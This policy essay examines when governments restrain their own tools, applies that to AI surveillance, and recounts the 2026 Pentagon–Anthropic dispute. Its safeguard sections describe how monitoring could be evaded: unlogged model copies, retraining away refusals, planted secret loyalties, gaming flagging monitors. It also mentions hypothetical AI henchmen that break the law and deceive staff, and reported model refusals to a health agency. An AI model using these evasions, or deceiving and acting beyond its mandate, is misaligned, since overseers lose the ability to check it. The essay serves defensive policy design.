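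In April 2026 the immigration agency ICE acknowledged for the first time that it used spyware, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026). ICE had signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, another spyware company, in 2024. The Biden administration paused the contract, the Trump administration revived it in August 2025, and a notice in January 2026 closed it. ICE has not said which product it uses now. It says the spyware helps it investigate foreign terrorist groups and fentanyl traffickers and that it complies with Biden's order.

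The NSA's phone-records programme ended for different reasons. After 2015, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those of people in contact with a suspect's number and of those people's contacts. If everyone has 100 contacts, one suspect leads to 100 people and then to as many as 10,000 more. The NSA collected about 151 million records in 2016 and 534 million in 2017, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

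The NSA also kept receiving records it had no right to hold, even after it tried to fix the problem. PCLOB puts the programme's cost at more than $100 million over three years. In that time it produced only two leads the FBI did not already have, the New York Times reported in 2020. The NSA suspended the programme and deleted the records. In a letter quoted by The Washington Times (2019), Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, attributed this to the programme's intelligence value, its costs, and problems with compliance and data quality.

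In the same letter, Coats asked Congress to renew the legal power to run the programme, in case it became useful again. Two members of PCLOB concluded that the programme was "not worth the candle", but thought that a well-designed one with fewer legal restrictions might succeed. Low value and legal trouble therefore explain this case almost completely. The law mattered because there would have been no compliance errors without rules to break.

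### Comparing the cases

| Case | Low value to the holder | Substitute | Fear of retaliation | Outside verification | Leader's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US germ weapons | Yes, according to the official review | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Minor | None | Nixon wanted credit as a peacemaker |
| Soviet germ weapons (no restraint) | No, judging by the investment | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Too weak to stop the programme | None | Leaders backed the programme |
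| South African bombs | Yes, after 1989 | Stronger conventional forces than its neighbours | Minor by 1989 | Only after dismantling | De Klerk disliked the bomb |
| Blinding lasers | Fairly low | Guns and dazzling lasers | Yes | No inspections, but injuries would show | Little evidence |
| Nuclear non-use | Varied from war to war | Conventional forces | Strong between nuclear powers | Nobody can hide an attack | Varied |
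| Pegasus at the FBI | No | Other hacking tools | None, but bad publicity | None at the time | No sign of objections in principle |
| NSA phone records | Yes | Other surveillance powers | None | PCLOB and a court | No sign of objections in principle |

The most common condition is that the holder had a substitute for the tool, which was true in every case, including the Soviet one. A substitute reduces B, because B counts only what the tool adds to what the holder could do anyway. Suppose the search on the opposition leader is worth 10 to the director in the invented state, and ordinary police work would provide 4 of that. The model adds only 6, which is less than the expected loss of 9 in the original example, so the director refrains. If a better model makes the search worth 20, the model adds 16 and the director runs the search, although the inspector and the penalty haven't changed.

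The phone-records case is weak evidence about AI, because the agency gave up the tool after it produced only two leads for $100 million, and might have kept one that produced 200. The wars in which a nuclear power accepted stalemate or defeat are stronger evidence, because the gains from winning were large, but everyone would have seen a nuclear weapon being used.

Outside verification rarely caused restraint. South Africa, for example, had already dismantled its bombs when the inspectors arrived. Verification matters more for showing others whether they can rely on a government's restraint, and it might have exposed the Soviet programme years earlier. Where circumstances only make restraint possible, a leader's preference can bring it about. That restraint lasts no longer than the leader's time in power unless the leader destroys the tool, as happened in South Africa.

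### Surveillance with AI

Few of these conditions hold for AI used in surveillance. Its value rises as the models improve, and human analysts can't replace a model that can read every citizen's file. An agency may give up one supplier's product, but it loses little if it can buy a similar one.

The targets cannot retaliate in kind, and they may never learn of a search. Unless an inspector has complete logs, the only remaining restraint is the leader's preference, which may fail to bind the agency, as Nixon's order failed to bind the CIA.

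Errors like the NSA's could also help restrain AI surveillance, at least where a court punishes them. But an agency could use AI to find and remove records it should not have, which would make the programme more useful and leave fewer legal reasons to close it.

### Cyber operations

AI that finds software flaws is useful for both spying on foreign networks and damaging them. Fear of retaliation gives states some reason not to cause great damage, such as a long national blackout, because their own power grids are vulnerable too. They have much less reason to refrain from espionage, which most governments practise and expect from others.

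Even with destructive cyberattacks, governments have less reason to hold back than with nuclear weapons, because the victim may not know who was responsible. Russian hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. In 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia. Like a germ weapon, it harmed people its makers had presumably not meant to attack, and they released it despite that risk.

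Attackers have another reason to hold back, since a victim who discovers an attack can repair the flaw it used. A state may therefore save its best methods for a crisis. AI weakens this reason if it can quickly find new flaws. Verification is also very difficult, because a state can copy an attack program in seconds and store it anywhere.

### A superintelligence its holder could not control

Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. If its holder could not control it, it would resemble the weapons Nixon gave up. A government could then hold back out of fear of the system, and it could use narrower AI for much of the military and scientific work it wanted done.

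The government would have to believe in the danger, though, and rivals could still change its decision. Suppose it sees a 70 per cent chance of keeping control of the system, which it values at 100, and a 30 per cent chance of losing control, which it values at −1,000. The expected value of building the system is then 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −230, so a government without rivals would refrain.

Now suppose that if the government does not build the system, a rival will build it with probability r and have the same chance of controlling it as the government would. If the rival controlled it, the government would lose 200. If building first would stop the rival, the expected value of refraining is −r × (0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 200) = −440r. Refraining is better only if r is below 230/440, or about 52 per cent. A government that thinks r is higher will build the system even though it expects the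 system to do more harm than good.

The numbers are invented, but they show why verification matters more here than it did for South Africa, which did not need to know what anyone else was building. The Soviet programme is a warning against relying on a treaty without inspectors to halt AI. Large data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories because they need a lot of power and many chips. But inspectors would still need to know what the computers are doing, since the same chips can train a superintelligence or run an ordinary commercial model.

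## Choosing limits that a government cannot easily remove

After the NSA stopped its phone-records programme, officials wanted to keep the option of restarting it. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs under de Klerk, so his successors had no such option. Other people therefore had much more reason to rely on South Africa's restraint than on the NSA's.

Few governments will destroy an AI tool they have just paid for, so restraint usually depends on safeguards around the tool. We can compare these safeguards by asking who can remove them, whether they work when the tool is secret, and whether they last through an emergency.

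### Laws, deadlines and money

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that the Pentagon could rescind its directive on autonomous weapons at any time. A US president needs majorities in both houses of Congress to repeal a statute, and opponents get time to organise and a recorded vote to campaign on.

A president who cannot repeal a statute may still decline to follow it. The Presidential Records Act of 1978, passed after Watergate, makes a president's records public property and requires the White House to preserve them. In April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the act was unconstitutional and that Trump did not have to comply. A court ordered the White House to obey the act, according to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026).

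That dispute reached a judge, but most do not. Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* explains that the president's interpretation of the law binds the executive branch, and that courts cannot review most of what the branch does. A statute on a secret tool therefore needs an outsider who can check whether the agency complies and take it to court if it does not. The invented state could let its inspector sue on behalf of people who do not know that the security service has searched for them.

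*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a successful lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and that US officials often have legal immunity or an employer who pays the damages.

An expiry date forces supporters of a power to win a vote to keep it. The lapse of Section 702 had little immediate effect because the court's approval remained in force after the law expired, but the invented state could avoid this by ending every approval on the day the law expires. A deadline can also help an agency, because legislators who fear blame for the next attack may renew the power without changing it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) argues that Congress has a better chance to reform Section 702 now that the deadline has passed and "the sky has not yet fallen".

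Yearly funding gives a legislature similar leverage, as long as the tool needs new money every year. The Trump administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in a separate package that the Senate could pass by simple majority, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Pentagon argued that this route would give it more flexibility to make large, one-time investments. But once a data centre exists, later legislators can withhold only its running costs. Agencies may also find money elsewhere. Poland bought Pegasus partly with money meant for victims of crime, so auditors have to look beyond an agency's own budget.

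Insiders can expose what judges and legislators don't see. Forethought wants national security staff to be free to take their concerns to Congress. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a dissent channel for a government AI project. A representative would argue the case so that the person who raised it stays anonymous, and someone would have to resolve the dispute. These protections fail if managers can punish the insider on another pretext, and they weaken as AI replaces staff. Failure is hard to spot because a year without complaints may mean either that nothing happened or that people were afraid to complain.

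### Logs and shared approval

A log is tamper-evident if nobody can change it without leaving a sign. One common method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone in the invented state's security service deletes the search on the opposition leader, every later fingerprint changes. The service could hide the deletion by recalculating them all, so it has to send the latest fingerprint to the inspector and a court every night. An altered log will not match their copies. The fingerprints do not reveal what anyone searched for, so even a secretive agency can send them.

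This method cannot detect a false reason for a search, or a search that never entered the log, such as one made with the FBI's old filter. A service that holds the model's weights could also run a second copy without a log. Auditors can look for such a copy by comparing the log with the computing time the service's chips have used. If logged searches account for only 60 per cent of that time, the service has to explain the rest.

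Forethought proposes that US agencies log all their use of AI, that these logs count as federal records, and that software flag suspicious behaviour to a body such as the surveillance court or a congressional committee. Suppliers would struggle to do this monitoring because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data. Suppose 100 of the service's 100,000 yearly searches are improper, and a model flags 90 of these along with 1 per cent of the proper ones. The inspector would receive 1,089 cases, of which about one in twelve would be improper. A small staff could read that many, but officers might learn which reasons for a search avoid a flag.

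Requiring several parties to approve a search can stop an improper one before it happens. Suppose the service wants to search for a citizen, and a judge and the inspector each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving an improper request. If they decide independently, the request succeeds 19 per cent of the time when either approval is enough, and 1 per cent of the time when both are required.

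Requiring two officials to approve a request is slower than requiring only one. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being available within the hour, at least one is available 99 per cent of the time, but both are available only 81 per cent of the time. The second approval also adds no protection if the president appointed both officials and they always decide alike. If each would approve 10 per cent of improper requests, 10 per cent would still succeed.

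Approvals that arrive within seconds suggest that nobody is reading the requests. A very high approval rate is ambiguous, because the service may be submitting only proper requests. An outside auditor could submit invented improper requests and count how many are approved. For weapons, Forethought also suggests limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, and geofencing, which stops a machine from operating in certain areas, such as around a parliament.

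### AI that refuses illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues want to build the refusal into the AI itself. A law-following AI works loyally for its user but refuses illegal orders and does not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They contrast it with "AI henchmen", which break the law for their boss whenever they expect to get away with it, in effect applying the inequality B > pC + D on the boss's behalf.

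Their main argument is that AI lacks some of the reasons people have to obey the law, such as fear of prison. In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a prisoner, whose eyesight is permanently damaged. Under US law the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay. If an AI ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. The relevant statute covers only a "person", the AI deceived the staff who withheld the medicine, and the state itself may be immune.

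Under the proposal, an agency would have to show that an AI follows the law before using it in a sensitive role, for example by having it reach a minimum score on a test. Courts could cancel decisions made by AI henchmen, and government chips could block uncertified systems. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider keeping AI out of government altogether, but they are sceptical because citizens would lose the benefits, officials may need AI to supervise private AI, and foreign rivals might use AI anyway.

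Reliability is probably a bigger obstacle to getting AI to follow the law than legal knowledge. A 2025 model earned several A+ grades in law school exams, whereas a 2022 model earned no better than a B, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. But current training methods do not guarantee that a model will keep obeying the law once it is in use.

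It is also unclear which laws the AI should follow. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence, over minor rules such as bans on jaywalking. The laws of war are harder for an AI to follow because they require commanders to weigh harm to civilians against military advantage, which no formula can do for them. A weapon that is too permissive will kill civilians needlessly, while one that is too cautious may fail to attack a lawful target and leave soldiers in danger.

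A law-following AI also will not stop a search that is legal but outside the mandate. If the invented state's legislature lets the service search for "threats to stability", the model can look up opposition donors without breaking any rule. The law therefore has to state the mandate in words narrow enough for the model to apply.

Someone also has to decide what the law means. If the AI relies on its own reading, it may reach an odd conclusion and act on it in thousands of cases. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many rules that bind the executive are never tested in court. O'Keefe and colleagues add that, when predicting a ruling, the AI must not count on a bribed judge, hidden evidence or a presidential pardon.

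If the AI follows the president's interpretation, it will obey any order the president's lawyers are willing to approve. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the executive to use AI that sometimes rejects the president's reading. Giving the decision to a single judge is also risky, because one mistaken ruling could change the behaviour of every AI in the government. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest panels of randomly chosen judges. In the invented state, the model could pause when interpretations conflict and refer the question to such a panel, though this would take longer.

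The proposal is weakest against a government that can retrain the model. If the security service holds the weights, it can train the model on examples of obedience until the model stops refusing. The service could also add a secret loyalty to the president. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the only US agencies able to check models for such loyalties belong to the executive, which has both the "means and motive" to put them there.

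An outside inspector could keep a fingerprint of the weights that passed the test, and the chips could be built to run only weights that match it. This works only if the executive does not control the chips as well. Law-following AI is therefore a good defence against an official who misuses a model that someone else controls, but a poor one against a government that controls the model, the chips and the test.

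### Legislatures, courts and rival suppliers

Legislators and judges will struggle to supervise AI if only the executive has good systems. National security secrecy adds to the difficulty by hiding AI systems that are already hard to understand, a problem Lawfare describes as a "double black box". Forethought recommends giving lawmakers and judges training, custom tools and technical staff, and expanding the capacity of Congress's audit office to examine AI in national security. It also recommends reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995.

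Equal access can fail if the executive supplies a weaker version of its model. Outside testers could discover this by giving both versions the same problems. Equal access also fails if the legislature's majority does not want to find anything, because there would then be few audits or hearings even with the tools in place.

Using several suppliers protects a government against a hidden loyalty in one company's model, because inspectors can use a rival's model to look for it. But having several suppliers also lets the government more easily replace one that refuses an abusive use.

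### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing Palestinian civilians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit had collected millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank and used AI to analyse the audio, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*. Employees and activists had already objected to such uses.

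Microsoft opened a review and found preliminary evidence supporting the report, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. He cited the company's terms of service and said it did not allow mass surveillance of civilians.

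By then the recordings had probably been gone from Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands for weeks. The unit appears to have moved them out of the country within days of the report. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Guardian report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to questions about this.

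Microsoft therefore ended part of its own involvement, but there is no sign that this ended the surveillance. Amnesty International notes that the company also continued to supply the defence ministry with other products, including for security and military purposes. Microsoft did act during a war, when many other safeguards give way. But it acted only after journalists had exposed the system, so its terms of service would have done little if the system had stayed secret.

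Unit 8200 may well have been acting within its government's mandate. If so, the case is evidence about how strong a supplier's limits are, but not about whether Israel kept a promise to its citizens.

### Should a company restrict an elected government?

The Israeli government could fairly object that nobody elected Microsoft. A company answers to its shareholders, sees only part of the evidence and may impose its managers' politics on another country. If it can switch off a military system during a war, soldiers may die because of a contract dispute. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly argue that democratically enacted laws are a more legitimate source of limits on AI than a developer's own values.

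In Microsoft's defence, it only declined to help Israel store and analyse intercepted calls, and did not forbid the interception itself. A supplier's refusal also matters more when the people affected, like Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, cannot vote the government out. Once AI has replaced the clerks and soldiers who might have refused an order, a supplier may be one of the few outsiders still able to refuse.

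The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic raises the same question. A reasonable answer depends on when and how the company sets its limits. If it publishes narrow limits before signing a contract, the government can choose another supplier. If it adds a new limit during an operation, it may leave soldiers without a system they rely on. A legislature can also fairly decide, in a public statute, that some limits are unacceptable in military contracts, because voters can see that decision and punish legislators for it, which they can't do when a ministry removes the same limits in a secret contract.

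### US legislation in December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted the main limits it was considering on military and intelligence uses of AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for 2026 did include some AI provisions, such as one on a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's models.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the yearly bill that sets military policy. According to Arms Control Today, the draft would write into law the Pentagon's rule on "appropriate levels of human judgment" and its existing reviews of autonomous weapons. Operators would have to be able to intervene or shut a system down, and the systems would have to record how they selected targets. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and would forbid AI from deciding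 to launch a nuclear weapon.

The Pentagon could not rescind these rules on its own. But the office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The draft is also less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' proposals, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

The House passed its version of the defence bill in July (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the Senate version had still passed only in committee by mid-October. Disputes over Iran and military spending still threaten the bill.

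Meanwhile, the executive is building new institutions. A Pentagon memo published on 3 December sets milestones for an Autonomous Warfare Command by next October, although support for the command in the defence bill looks doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill that has not become law, would require the government to get a warrant before searching Section 702 intelligence data for an American's communications, with exceptions for emergencies. Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, but some members of Congress fear that it would slow urgent investigations.

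Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will be well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so new statutes will require President Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Democrats can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without either, and they have signalled that they will examine federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools.

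### A package for the invented state

| Safeguard | Who can remove it | Does it work in secret? | Does it survive an emergency? | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive directive | The executive alone | Only if staff follow it | Poorly | Waivers or a new directive |
| Statute | The legislature, though the executive may reinterpret it | Only with an outside inspector | Fairly well | Secret legal opinions |
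| Expiry date | The legislature, by renewing the power | Yes, if approvals end too | Poorly, since renewal is likely | Use continues after the date |
| Yearly funding | The legislature | Partly | Poorly | Money from other budgets |
| Courts | The legislature, or a government that ignores rulings | Only if someone can sue | Fairly well, but slowly | Ignored rulings |
| Protected whistleblowing | The legislature, or managers who retaliate | Yes, if insiders may speak to outsiders | Partly | Retaliation |
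| Log with outside copies | Whoever controls the computers | Yes | Yes, since it does not delay searches | Mismatched fingerprints or unexplained computing |
| Shared approval | Whoever controls the software or the appointments | Yes | Only if approval is quick | Fake requests get through |
| Law-following AI | Whoever can retrain it | Yes | Yes, unless the law changes | Changed weights or failed tests |
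| Supplier's limits | The supplier, or a customer who switches | Poorly | Sometimes | The customer moves its data |
| AI for legislatures and courts | The legislature's majority | Yes, with security clearances | Fairly well | Few audits |

The invented state should combine safeguards that are unlikely to fail together. Its legislature could pass a statute that lets the government use the record-linking model only to look for foreign spies, and that defines "spy" narrowly. The statute would cover filters and purchased data as well as ordinary searches. It would expire after two years, along with every approval granted under it.

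Every night, the service would send fingerprints of its log to the inspector and a court. Their staff would read the full log with the help of a model from another supplier, and the service's employees could report abuses to them without risking their jobs. The inspector would also hold a fingerprint of the tested weights. A separate agency would manage the chips, which would not run a retrained version until outside testers had approved it.

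The service would need approval from the judge or the inspector to search for an ordinary citizen. In an emergency it could search first and request approval within six hours. It would need both approvals before searching for a politician, journalist or judge, even in an emergency. The president's party could still repeal these rules if it had a majority, but it would have to do so in public.

The package makes the service slower. On the earlier figures, the judge and the inspector are both available within the hour only 81 per cent of the time, so about one in five urgent searches for a politician or journalist would have to wait. Some of those people may be spies, and one may escape because of the delay. The legislature would have to accept that risk, because searches for politicians and journalists are the ones most likely to affect who governs.

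Outside oversight also makes the tool less secret. If 20 people in the service know how the model finds spies, and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of leaking this in a year, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent. If another 40 people in the court, the inspectorate and the legislature also know, the chance rises to 26 per cent, and foreign spies could learn from a leak which payments and journeys to avoid. The state can reduce this risk by showing most of the outsiders the logs but not the model's methods. Some risk remains because anyone who knows enough to expose a search for the president's rival may also know enough to expose an operation against a real spy.

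## Applying the checks to the United States in 2026

The United States government runs frontier models on its classified networks, and in 2026 it publicly fought one of the suppliers over who may limit how the models are used. Court records from that dispute show what the Pentagon wanted, what it threatened to do and what it kept using, so we can apply the six checks to a real government.

The tools in this case are the frontier models that the US executive holds for defence, foreign intelligence and safety testing. The government would fail to refrain if it applied them to the political or private lives of Americans, either secretly or by widening the mandate.

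### From a $200 million contract to a blacklist

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and eventually allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

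In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft wording by email. Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons alone. The talks grew tenser after an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture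 of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security, declaring it a supply-chain risk and cutting it off from government work. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

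Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours (Huamani 2026, *Judge*).

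Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts because one of the laws sends all challenges to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin in California heard its challenge to the other designation and to the orders Trump and Hegseth had posted online.

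Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law, section 3252 of Title 10, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit this definition. In a four-page memo, the Pentagon had justified designating Anthropic under that law by warning that the company could disable Claude during a battle. But Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon's lawyers no longer defended the claim in court.

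On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. He counted this as manipulation, though he said the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" (quoted in RedState).

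Katsas also relied on a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Katsas still thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

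Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to penalise an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

The two rulings are compatible on the law because they interpret different statutes, only one of which requires an adversary. They are much harder to reconcile on motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the government had acted only because Anthropic refused a contract term.

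Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Katsas argued from the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and still won the $200 million contract, and the Pentagon acted only when the negotiations failed. But Anthropic's two limits were just as old, and the Pentagon had not regarded them as a security risk either. Amodei's final refusal was also a public statement, so timing alone cannot show whether the Pentagon was reacting to the refusal or to the speech.

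The government's statements support both courts' accounts of its motives. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose in his post, which fits the D.C. Circuit's account. The Pentagon wrote in its memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which fits Lin's. The government probably had both motives. On either account, it was willing to seriously harm a supplier that refused to allow two uses.

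Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

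Such requests usually fail. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Both rulings apply for now. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the wider ban, while the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its own systems and contracts. The Pentagon had not fully used that power by 19 October. It still had not posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

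### Should the supplier have a say?

The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier should not decide military operations, because voters did not choose its staff and its permission could come too late. Michael told the California court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of its limits. If dozens of drones were approaching a warship faster than the crew could approve each shot, the captain could not wait for that call.

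The Pentagon also cannot fully inspect the AI models it buys. Government lawyers told Lin that the models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. A supplier could therefore train a refusal into a model without testers finding it. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

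Anthropic can reply that the Pentagon knew about the two limits from the start. The company offered to help the military move to another supplier, and said it was describing what its models could do safely, not second-guessing commanders. The executive's question about the Venezuelan operation is harder to defend because it concerned a particular mission. Still, Anthropic did nothing to stop that use.

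The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. The argument also partly supports barring contractors from using Claude in their work for the military, since a contractor might build Claude into a weapon that then failed to fire. It does not justify barring them from using Claude in work unrelated to the military, which Hegseth's announcement also did.

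### What the agencies went on using

On 7 April Anthropic announced a programme that would use its new model, Mythos, to defend computer systems. It gave only about 40 organisations access because it considered the model too good at cyberattacks for a wider release. Later that month Axios reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security.

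Lin had suspended the government-wide ban on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the Pentagon's other designation. The Pentagon had given its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. That grace period explains why staff kept using older versions of Claude, but it is a poor explanation for why they started using a new model.

The NSA's use of Mythos is unclear. Other organisations mainly used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and the NSA may have done the same. The case suggests that an agency will keep using a valuable tool even when its own department has declared the supplier a danger. It is not an example of a government misusing a tool it had seized, because Anthropic supplied the model willingly.

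The reported military uses of Claude are also poor evidence about surveillance at home. According to the D.C. Circuit's April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the department began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military has confirmed using AI tools in the war with Iran and says people made the final decisions, but this does not establish that Claude was one of those tools.

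| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses | Both courts' rulings | Documented |
| It threatened and then blacklisted a supplier that refused | Public posts and court records | Documented |
| Agencies kept working with the blacklisted supplier | California ruling | Documented |
| The NSA used Mythos | Two unnamed sources | Reported, purpose unknown |
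| The military used Claude in capturing Maduro | Media reports in the court record | Reported |
| The government used a frontier model for unlawful domestic surveillance | None public | Not documented |

Neither court decided whether the government had used Claude to spy on Americans, because the dispute was about permission. The lack of public evidence is only slightly reassuring. Suppose an observer initially put the chance of such misuse at 20 per cent, and the chance that outsiders would have discovered it by now at 10 per cent. Finding nothing should then lower the estimate of misuse only to about 18 per cent (0.18/0.98).

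### Early access and a new task force

The executive order of 2 June 2026 gives the government another way to obtain frontier models, through voluntary early access for up to 30 days. According to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, an earlier draft asked for 90 days, but Trump rejected it on 21 May after speaking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser.

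Officials disagreed about the policy. Unnamed White House sources told Politico that Sacks favoured innovation, while Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos because foreign adversaries might turn them into weapons. If the sources are right, Hegseth wanted more limits on everyone else's access to frontier models and fewer on his own department's use of them. That position is coherent for a defence secretary, but governments usually start exempting themselves from restrictions in this way.

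Under the order, early access is subject to requirements on confidentiality and use, within a voluntary framework that the agencies set up. Those requirements matter more than the number of days, because a tester who finds that a model can break into a network also learns how to use it to do so.

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four officials. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks and told companies that it would not tolerate late reports of incidents. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

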